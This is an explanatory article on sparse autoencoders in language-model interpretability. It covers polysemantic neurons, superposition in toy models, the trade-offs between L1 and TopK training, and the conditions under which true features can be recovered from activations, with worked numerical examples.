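# Polysemantic neurons and the limits of L1 and TopK sparse autoencoders in recovering features

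## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Interpreting individual neurons works badly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE represents the neurons' activity with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit responds to a single concept.

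How well a sparse autoencoder recovers features depends on how it is trained. Two well-known methods are the L1 penalty and TopK, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes a characteristic fault in each. The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. TopK can produce a different set of features when only the random seed changes.

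### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, a token's state is a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector $x$. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, $d$ is 512 on the main pathway between layers, called the residual stream. Each layer contains a feedforward block, or MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

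*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for the numbers that come out of this nonlinear step. This restriction makes sense because, where a network is purely linear, one can rotate all its activation vectors, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get exactly the same output. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate there to mean something. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and gives single neurons at least a chance of being meaningful.

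If concepts don't correspond to single coordinates, the next simplest guess is that they correspond to directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides it into two claims: that an activation breaks down into features that can be understood independently, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Only this last step is linear, so a feature such as whether a text is about medieval law may still be a very complicated function of the words. The paper's main argument for the hypothesis is that the next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, which can read off a direction in one step but not a curved arrangement.

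The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is decent but patchy. The classic example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, got 75% of such analogies right on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a case where the result depended on what researchers took the features to be. They trained a model on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear readouts to its activations. The readouts reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black discs from white, but 99% at distinguishing "my disc" from "your disc".

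The linear representation hypothesis also has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and others represent numbers on a spiral. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, looks false. The weak version, that some are, is hard to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. SAE research mostly takes it as a working assumption. An SAE can only represent features as directions, so at best it can cover a circle with several of them.

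### An activation as a sparse sum

Suppose the network represents $n$ features with directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each a vector of length one. Then an activation is

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i v_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and the coefficient $h_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The coefficients are zero or positive, since the opposite of a feature's direction would often mean something quite different, and on any one input nearly all of them are zero. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to predict the word "burglary": its activation might be some amount of "muddy footprint" plus some amount of "broken window", and nothing from the thousands of other concepts it can represent.

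A toy version with two dimensions and three features shows most of what matters. Let the offset be $b = (2, 1)$ and the directions

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad v_3 = (-0.6, -0.8).$$

If feature 1 is present with strength 4 and feature 3 with strength 5, the activation is $(2,1) + 4v_1 + 5v_3 = (3,-3)$. Someone who sees only $(3,-3)$ can't uniquely determine the strengths, even if they know all three directions, because $(2,1) + 7v_1 + 4v_2 + 10v_3$ gives the same point. That solution uses three features and the correct one uses two, so a preference for few active features selects the correct one.

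The example deliberately has more features than dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues argue that networks represent many more features than that by using slightly overlapping directions, which they call superposition. A dictionary with only $d$ directions would then have to omit or merge features, so it needs to be "overcomplete", meaning that it has more than $d$ directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

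### The SAE step by step

An SAE has $M$ hidden units, called latents. Each latent $m$ has an encoder direction $w_m$ for detecting a feature, a unit-length decoder direction $u_m$ for reconstructing the activation, and a bias $b_m$. The decoder directions form the dictionary.

1. Subtract the pre-bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, a learned vector that centres the data: $\bar{x} = x - b_{\text{pre}}$.
2. Apply the encoder. Each latent gets a pre-activation $y_m = w_m \cdot \bar{x} + b_m$.
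3. Apply the nonlinearity, $z_m = \phi(y_m)$, where $\phi$ is ReLU in the simplest case. The number $z_m$ is the latent's activation.
4. Decode: $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_m z_m u_m$.
5. Measure the squared error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Training averages this over many activations and adjusts all the parameters to lower it.

Suppose an SAE has the perfect dictionary, $u_m = v_m$, with $b_{\text{pre}} = (2,1)$ and the other biases at zero. Subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the toy activation $(3,-3)$ gives $(1,-4)$. If the encoder directions equal the decoder directions, the pre-activations are $1$, $-4$ and $2.6$. ReLU sets the second to zero, so the SAE correctly finds features 1 and 3, but with strengths 1 and 2.6 instead of 4 and 5. The two directions point partly against each other, so each feature lowers the other's pre-activation. The reconstruction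 is $(1.44, -1.08)$, with a squared error of 6.12.

Different encoder directions fix this. With $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, $w_2 = (0,1)$ and $w_3 = (0, -1.25)$, the latent activations are exactly 4, 0 and 5, and the error is zero. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that tilted away from one another, which reduced crosstalk. They therefore let the encoder and decoder weights differ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) instead tied the weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Tying halves the memory and makes clear which direction represents each feature. They saw no loss in performance on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations.

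However, the repair introduces new errors. If features 1 and 2 are active at strengths 3 and 4, the new encoder misses feature 1, while the tied encoder would have recovered both exactly. One matrix multiplication and a ReLU can't correctly separate every combination of features. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally hard, but stronger approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger one might find features that the language model itself can't use, since its layers are similar to the encoder's.

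### Why the squared error is not enough

Nothing in the five steps forces sparsity, and without it the problem has infinitely many solutions. For any $d$ perpendicular directions, an SAE can have two latents per direction, one pointing forwards and one backwards. Since $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$ for all $t$, this SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, even though its directions need not have anything to do with the true features. Such solutions can be recognised by their lack of sparsity, since about $d$ latents are active on every input.

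Experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features behind them. For its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the AI safety company Conjecture built artificial activations from known directions. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the SAEs had low reconstruction error but recovered the known directions poorly. Cunningham and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on a real model, Pythia-410M, using sentences in which the model must identify who receives an object. They replaced latent activations with those from a sentence with a different recipient, then measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that other sentence. A sparse dictionary needed fewer replacements than principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, to bring the predictions equally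 close. A dictionary trained without a sparsity term had no such advantage.

So every practical SAE adds something that keeps most latents at zero:

- The **L1 penalty** adds a cost $\lambda \sum_m z_m$ to the squared error, where the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts. Latents that contribute little to the reconstruction fall to zero, and the ones that remain feel the same downward pull.
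- **TopK** leaves the squared error as it is and changes step 3: on each input it keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Whoever trains the SAE therefore picks the number of active latents in advance.

The decoder directions $u_m$ have unit length so that training cannot lower the L1 penalty just by making the $u_m$ longer and the $z_m$ proportionally smaller, which would not make the $z_m$ any sparser.

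### Measuring an SAE

**L0** is the average number of latents active per input. In the toy example, it is 2 for the input $(3,-3)$. In a TopK SAE, it is $K$, provided at least $K$ pre-activations are positive.

**Explained variance** puts the squared error on a scale that doesn't depend on how large the activations are:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2},$$

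where $\mu$ is the mean activation and the sums run over the dataset. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0. Allowing more active latents generally makes reconstruction easier, so explained variance means little unless one also knows the L0.

A **dead latent** never, or almost never, activates. With ReLU, it tends to stay dead, because a latent whose output is always zero receives no gradient. Bricken and colleagues reinitialized latents that had not fired for 12,500 training steps, using inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. They also found a cluster of latents that fired very rarely, in one run on roughly one token in ten million, and people could interpret almost none of them. A wide SAE can therefore have far fewer working latents than its size suggests.

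**Cosine similarity** compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones; for $v_1$ and $v_3$ above it is $-0.6$. The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing whole dictionaries requires matching their directions first. Conjecture matched each true feature with the most similar learned direction, then averaged the similarities of these pairs to get the mean max cosine similarity.

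### From image patches to language models

The underlying idea is older than language models and comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They described 16 by 16 pixel patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on activity. One of the penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values, which is the L1 penalty. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges much like those the cells respond to, and they explained 90% of the image variance. The algorithm also recovered the right components from artificial images, including components that were not perpendicular. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997),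 covered the case of more patterns than dimensions, where the sparsity penalty determines which of the overlapping patterns are used.

In language, researchers applied sparse coding first to word vectors and later to transformer activations. After Elhage and colleagues proposed dictionary learning as a way to deal with superposition, researchers at Conjecture showed in toy experiments that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty could find the true feature directions. They had half expected it to reconstruct its inputs well but recover the directions badly.

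Two papers in autumn 2023 then presented evidence for SAEs on language models. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what each latent responds to, and scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. SAE latents scored clearly higher than the model's own coordinates and the older decomposition methods in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the lead shrank with depth and had almost gone by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues examined individual latents more closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. The neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

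Those latents are impressive, though Bricken and colleagues picked them because they were easy to check. They also looked for a single metric to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, but did not find one. Instead, they relied on a mix of reconstruction error, firing rates, toy models with known answers, and reading through examples by hand.

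## Why one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts

### Examples from vision and language models

One of the best-known polysemantic neurons belongs to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this neuron, labelled 4e:55, as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until a neuron responds strongly to it, produces cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts for 4e:55. It produces nothing that all three have in common, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a shared visual property that people overlook.

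Many other neurons in InceptionV1 come much closer to responding to a single concept. Some detect curves, each at its own angle. As the image slowly rotates, the response of one curve detector fades and the detector for the next angle becomes active. After thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical one is understandable. An explanation of polysemanticity must therefore allow for monosemantic neurons too.

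Clean neurons seem to be rarer in language models. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which responds to a mixture of citations and Korean text, is an extreme case but probably not an isolated one. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them (under 2%). That figure somewhat overstates polysemanticity, since an explanation can also fail because GPT-4 missed a pattern or because the neuron had none.

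Polysemantic neurons make it especially hard to trace how a network computes something. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, and nobody can examine these separately.

One of InceptionV1's middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network therefore mixes cars and dogs after having already separated them. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

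### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which is a feature by construction. Feature $i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the $n$ features into $m$ hidden dimensions, with $m < n$, and then tries to restore them:

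$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

A feature's importance represents how much it matters to the task. An error on a feature with importance 2 adds twice as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 1.

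Without the ReLU, this network never benefits from representing more features than its $m$ dimensions. It represents the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the five most important. As they made the features sparser, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. The overlap first involved the less important features and gradually extended to the most important ones.

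The ReLU makes this difference because it removes some of the interference. The output for feature $i$ is

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big),$$

so an active feature $j$ leaks into output $i$ in proportion to the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$. If feature $i$ is absent and the overlap is negative, the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the right answer. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Interference therefore does most of its damage when several features are active at once.

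Two features and one hidden dimension are enough to put numbers on this. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present. If the network ignores feature 2, the best it can do is to output its average value, $p/2$, and the expected loss is

$$I_2\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. With zero biases it restores either feature perfectly when the other is absent. When both are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is $1/6$, and both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is

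$$\frac{p^2 (I_1 + I_2)}{6}.$$

Ignoring a feature adds to the loss whenever that feature appears, while having two features share a neuron adds to it only when both appear. For two equally important features, each present on 5% of inputs, ignoring one adds 0.016 and sharing adds 0.0008. If both are always present, ignoring one adds 0.083 and sharing adds 0.33. The two losses are equal when each feature is present on 4/7 of inputs, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing it reduces the loss only when each is present on less than 16% of inputs.

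Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by training ten networks at each of many settings. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs containing each feature from 100% down to 1%. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. In one, the network uses the whole dimension for the first feature. In another, it uses the whole dimension for the second. In the third, where features are sparse and similarly important, the network stores the two in opposite directions. The borders are sharp, like phase changes in physics, because the best arrangement of weights jumps from one solution to another.

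Features in larger toy networks also form geometric arrangements. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stays at one half over a wide range of sparsity, because the features form pairs that point in opposite directions. At other levels of sparsity they form triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regular geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model, and there is no strong reason to expect the same shapes in a language model.

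### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows how superposition produces polysemantic neurons. Suppose that a network stores five equally important features in two hidden dimensions, as unit-length directions 72 degrees apart. The weights are then the cosines and sines of the angles:

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
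| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first neuron responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, and the second to features 2 and 3. Someone who studied either neuron alone would see it respond to unrelated concepts.

Strictly speaking, the two hidden dimensions are not neurons, because the toy model applies no nonlinearity to them. Rotating the whole pentagon would change the weights in the table but not the model's outputs. However, no rotation would make either dimension monosemantic, because any half of the plane contains at least two of the five directions.

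The network can still tell the features apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of about −0.31 on each output brings the two false positives to zero, but also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. Trained networks partly make up for the lowered output with directions slightly longer than 1.

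With two active features, the result depends on which two they are. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each has an output of 1.31 before the bias, which reduces both to 1. The other three outputs are negative, so the answer is exactly right. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the hidden vector is $(0.19, 0.59)$, which points in the direction of feature 2. The outputs for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 before the bias and zero after it, so the network misses both. It also wrongly detects feature 2, whose output is 0.31 after the bias.

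Such errors are tolerable if they are rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained their pentagon with five features, each present on 5% of inputs. At that rate, two or more of them occur together on only 2.3% of inputs, though that is a tenth of the inputs with any feature present.

The example also suggests which features should share dimensions. Two features in the pentagon can both be recovered when active together only if they are neighbours. In the toy models, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, and neighbouring ones if there isn't. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposing directions. This agrees with the explanation Bricken and colleagues suggested for their neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages: a passage is usually in one language at a time, so a network can store different languages in superposition with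 little interference.

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the individual dimensions matter. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons, 1,000 for each setting they showed, and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic. At some settings one network contained both kinds, roughly as InceptionV1 does. But the added ReLU doesn't help the network copy its input, and when the network had hidden biases, they became positive during training, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU, and found that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

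### Which features share a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

which one can read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and two features in opposite directions have capacity ½ each. In the pentagon, each feature has capacity $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2) = 0.4$. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total.

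Under the best allocation, a little more capacity reduces the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a partial share. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity to the feature that benefits more. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount at capacity 1, and it gets nothing if extra capacity would reduce the loss by less than this amount even at capacity 0. Partial shares are optimal only if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second. If returns increase instead, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing, and there is no superposition.

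Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ with fewer neurons than features, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and each neuron squares its input. A feature gets a partial share when

$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions, and $k$ is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when they are usually near zero and occasionally large. For $k \le 3$, no value of $v_i$ satisfies the condition. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, so sharing becomes possible once features are present on fewer than 60% of inputs. At 5%, $k$ is 36, and features whose importance differs by a factor of up to 17.5 can all have partial shares.

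This network has a different task and nonlinearity from the one that Elhage and colleagues studied, but it has the same three regions and dependence on sparsity, which makes superposition look less like a quirk of one toy model. But neither model proves much about the scale of superposition in real networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the toy model of Elhage and colleagues penalises even tiny positive interference, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore it. If so, real networks may have room for more features than the toy model suggests, because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many almost perpendicular directions.

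Capacity alone also can't determine whether a neuron is polysemantic, because rotating all the feature directions together leaves capacity unchanged but can turn a monosemantic neuron into a polysemantic one.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Suppose two neurons represent two features, in the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. These directions are perpendicular, so each feature has capacity 1 and there is no superposition. Yet each feature affects both neurons, because the directions don't line up with the neuron axes. A rotation of about 37 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

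On the residual stream such a mismatch is what one should expect. In an MLP layer the nonlinearity favours alignment with the neurons, but perhaps only weakly. If features are sparse, misaligned directions cause errors only on the few inputs where several features coincide, and noise in training may outweigh so small an incentive. Some tasks even favour a mixture. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers, which a network can do through the identity

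$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A neuron that helps approximate the first square responds when either $x$ or $y$ is large. One could call it polysemantic, or say that $x + y$ is the natural feature and the researcher was looking for the wrong concepts. By the essay's own account, this is unlikely to explain neurons that respond to plainly unrelated things, and the essay has no demonstration from a real model.

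Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons without superposition in networks they had trained specifically to avoid it. They forced activations to be extremely sparse, in some networks allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This makes overlapping directions useless, but the neurons still responded to several features. They attribute this to the loss function of language models, which rewards assigning high probability to the correct next token. For example, a network with a single neuron that is either on or off might have to represent four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the network always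 has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Their toy network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, with an added L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Before training, each feature has small random weights to all $m$ neurons. While the length of $W_i$ is below 1, a weight of size $w$ changes at a rate of roughly

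$$(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\, w - \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Large weights grow and small ones shrink. As $W_i$ approaches length 1, the size that a weight needs in order to keep growing increases, until only one weight is left. The neuron with the largest weight at the start therefore usually ends up representing the feature alone.

In a layer of $m$ neurons, two features have the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$. Among $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so roughly $n^2/2m$ pairs collide. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, and interference drives one feature off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay. That leaves about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256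 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and experiments over this range matched it fairly well.

The result depends on no two features ever occurring together in the training data, so that sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss. If features sometimes occurred together, training would tend to separate them. The result also depends on hidden neurons being able to take negative values, which lets one neuron represent two features with opposite signs, as an ordinary ReLU neuron can't. Chance collisions are a plausible cause of some polysemanticity, but this toy network provides little evidence of how much they contribute in a language model.

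### Telling the causes apart

In principle, these causes can be told apart. If features are merely misaligned with the neurons, some rotation would give each axis one feature. Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues has eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and they argue that the typical latent is interpretable. This seems to be evidence for superposition, though weaker than the eightfold ratio suggests, because the number of latents overstates the number of features. For example, at least four of those latents respond to Arabic and related scripts, and it is debatable whether they represent four features or parts of one.

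Chance collisions of the kind described above leave each feature on a single neuron, but the main Arabic latent has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are all negative. This fits superposition or a rotated basis much better than chance collisions. The car feature in InceptionV1, which is spread over several dog detectors, also supports these explanations.

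Widening the layer should also help distinguish superposition from chance collisions. In the toy models, superposition disappears once there are enough neurons for all the features that matter, whereas chance collisions decline only in proportion to $1/m$. This test is hard to interpret in a real network, because a wider layer may also represent features that the narrower one ignored.

A more practical test is to compare separately trained networks. If features share a neuron by chance, the combinations should differ from one network to the next, but if the combinations depend on which features occur together in the data, some should recur. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) used SAEs to search two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, for pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. The models shared some of these patterns, and interventions based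 on the shared patterns also affected other models. Since the two models started from different random weights, this is evidence against pure chance, though chance could still explain the patterns they did not share.

Superposition is probably the main reason neurons in language models respond to clearly unrelated concepts. It explains why features outnumber neurons, why each feature is spread over many neurons, and why the combinations partly recur. The other causes are hard to measure and even harder to rule out, and none of this evidence shows how much they contribute.

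### Neurons or latents as units of explanation

If superposition is the main cause, the obvious response is to use SAE latents instead of neurons as the units of explanation. The Arabic latent illustrates the benefit. Bricken and colleagues checked the 20 inputs that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic text for only one neuron, in a single example. They then trained a second language model from a different random start, and its SAE had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent. A researcher who studied only neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature, though both models represent it.

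Another option is to keep the neurons and describe them in more detail. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning each concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. A neuron could then be useful for several concepts, provided that they activate it to different degrees. The pentagon gives this idea some support, since the first neuron's response is 1 for one feature and 0.31 for two others. However, those two features are indistinguishable from this neuron's response at equal strength, and a weak instance of feature 1 can produce the same response as a strong instance of feature 2.

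To measure how common polysemanticity is, the same paper selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in a dataset. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlap by more than 60%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would count as polysemantic even though it represents a single concept.

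*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem with words that have several senses. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may look polysemantic but might only be detecting the word. The paper measures how many SAE latents behave like this. In the earliest layer tested, an SAE with 32,000 latents had about 34 active latents per word, of which 10 were active for both senses with little difference in strength. Quadrupling the number of latents hardly changed the proportion in that layer, from 32% to 33%, and raised it from 18% to 22% in a later layer. So a larger SAE doesn't solve the problem, and some of what researchers count as superposition, in neurons or in latents, is probably the effect of a shared word.

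Latents can also be polysemantic in the full sense. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this from the goal of reconstructing activations accurately with limited latent activity. When two features often occur together, an SAE can meet this goal better by mixing them in one latent (hedging) or dividing a feature among several latents (splitting). Earlier work attributed these problems to correlation between features and associated splitting with wide SAEs. The paper finds that both problems can arise in narrow SAEs and that frequent co-occurrence is enough to cause them. For example, two independent features that are each present on half of all inputs are uncorrelated but occur together on a quarter of inputs.

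Even if every latent were perfectly monosemantic, the connections between layers would still contain interference. Because feature directions overlap, the weights connect some unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these spurious connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example at a time.

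The case for using latents to find a specific concept is still stronger, because a concept can be spread so thinly over the neurons that none of them reveals it. But neurons are parts of the network itself, so studying them requires no second model with its own training method, and describing what a neuron computes involves no reconstruction error. This makes them a reasonable choice where they happen to be clean, as many are in InceptionV1. The pentagon suggests why we can't expect clean neurons everywhere. With five features and two neurons, even a perfect description of each neuron has to include several features.

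## When the true features can be recovered from activations

A network's features can't be observed directly, so an SAE has to infer both their directions and their strengths from activations alone. If two different sets of features explain the same activations equally well, no training method can identify the true set.

### What the activations leave open

Chen and colleagues write the sparse sums for a whole dataset as one matrix equation. Let the rows of $X$ be $N$ centred activation vectors, and let the rows of $V$ be the $n$ feature directions. Then

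$$X = HV,$$

where the entry $H_{\ell i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $\ell$. The matrix $H$ has no negative entries and only a few nonzero ones in each row. Researchers know $X$ and want $V$.

The equation can't determine $V$ completely. Swapping two rows of $V$, along with the matching columns of $H$, leaves the product unchanged, so the order of the features is arbitrary. Their scale is arbitrary too, since doubling a direction and halving its strengths also leaves the product unchanged. A feature can also be split in two, since one with direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 1 is indistinguishable from two with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ that always occur together, each at strength 0.625.

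Order and scale don't matter for interpretation, so recovery usually means finding, for every true feature, a learned direction that points the same way. Splitting matters more, because a researcher would see several latents where the network has one feature. Chen and colleagues allow for splitting in their definition of $\varepsilon$-identifiability. $V$ is $\varepsilon$-identifiable if, in every alternative factorisation of the same data that meets the same conditions, the directions fall into separate groups, one for each true feature, and some nonnegative combination of each group has a cosine similarity of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ with its feature. Because every feature needs its own group, no alternative can have fewer features than $V$.

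*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which full recovery means that the latents' activations equal the true strengths. The latents may be in a different order, and there may be extra latents that stay at zero. An SAE with perfect directions but systematically low activations meets only the first definition.

### Four conditions on the features

Chen and colleagues prove that the features are identifiable, by their definition, under four conditions. They scale each row of $H$ to length one and write $D_i$ for the set of inputs that contain feature $i$.

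- Few features per input: no row of $H$ has more than $s$ nonzero entries, and $s$ stays constant as the number of features $n$ grows.
- Adequate strength: the average of $H_{\ell i}$ over the inputs in $D_i$ stays above some constant for every feature.
- Low co-occurrence: the largest share of one feature's inputs that also contain a particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, or in symbols

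$$\rho_2 = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|D_i \cap D_j|}{|D_i|} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

- Nearly orthogonal directions: $|\cos(v_i, v_j)|$ is close to zero for every pair of features and shrinks as $n$ grows.

The theorem covers superposition and doesn't require $n$ to be known. But its conditions describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't give numerical upper limits for a particular network. Chen and colleagues also admit that near-orthogonality is hard to verify on real data.

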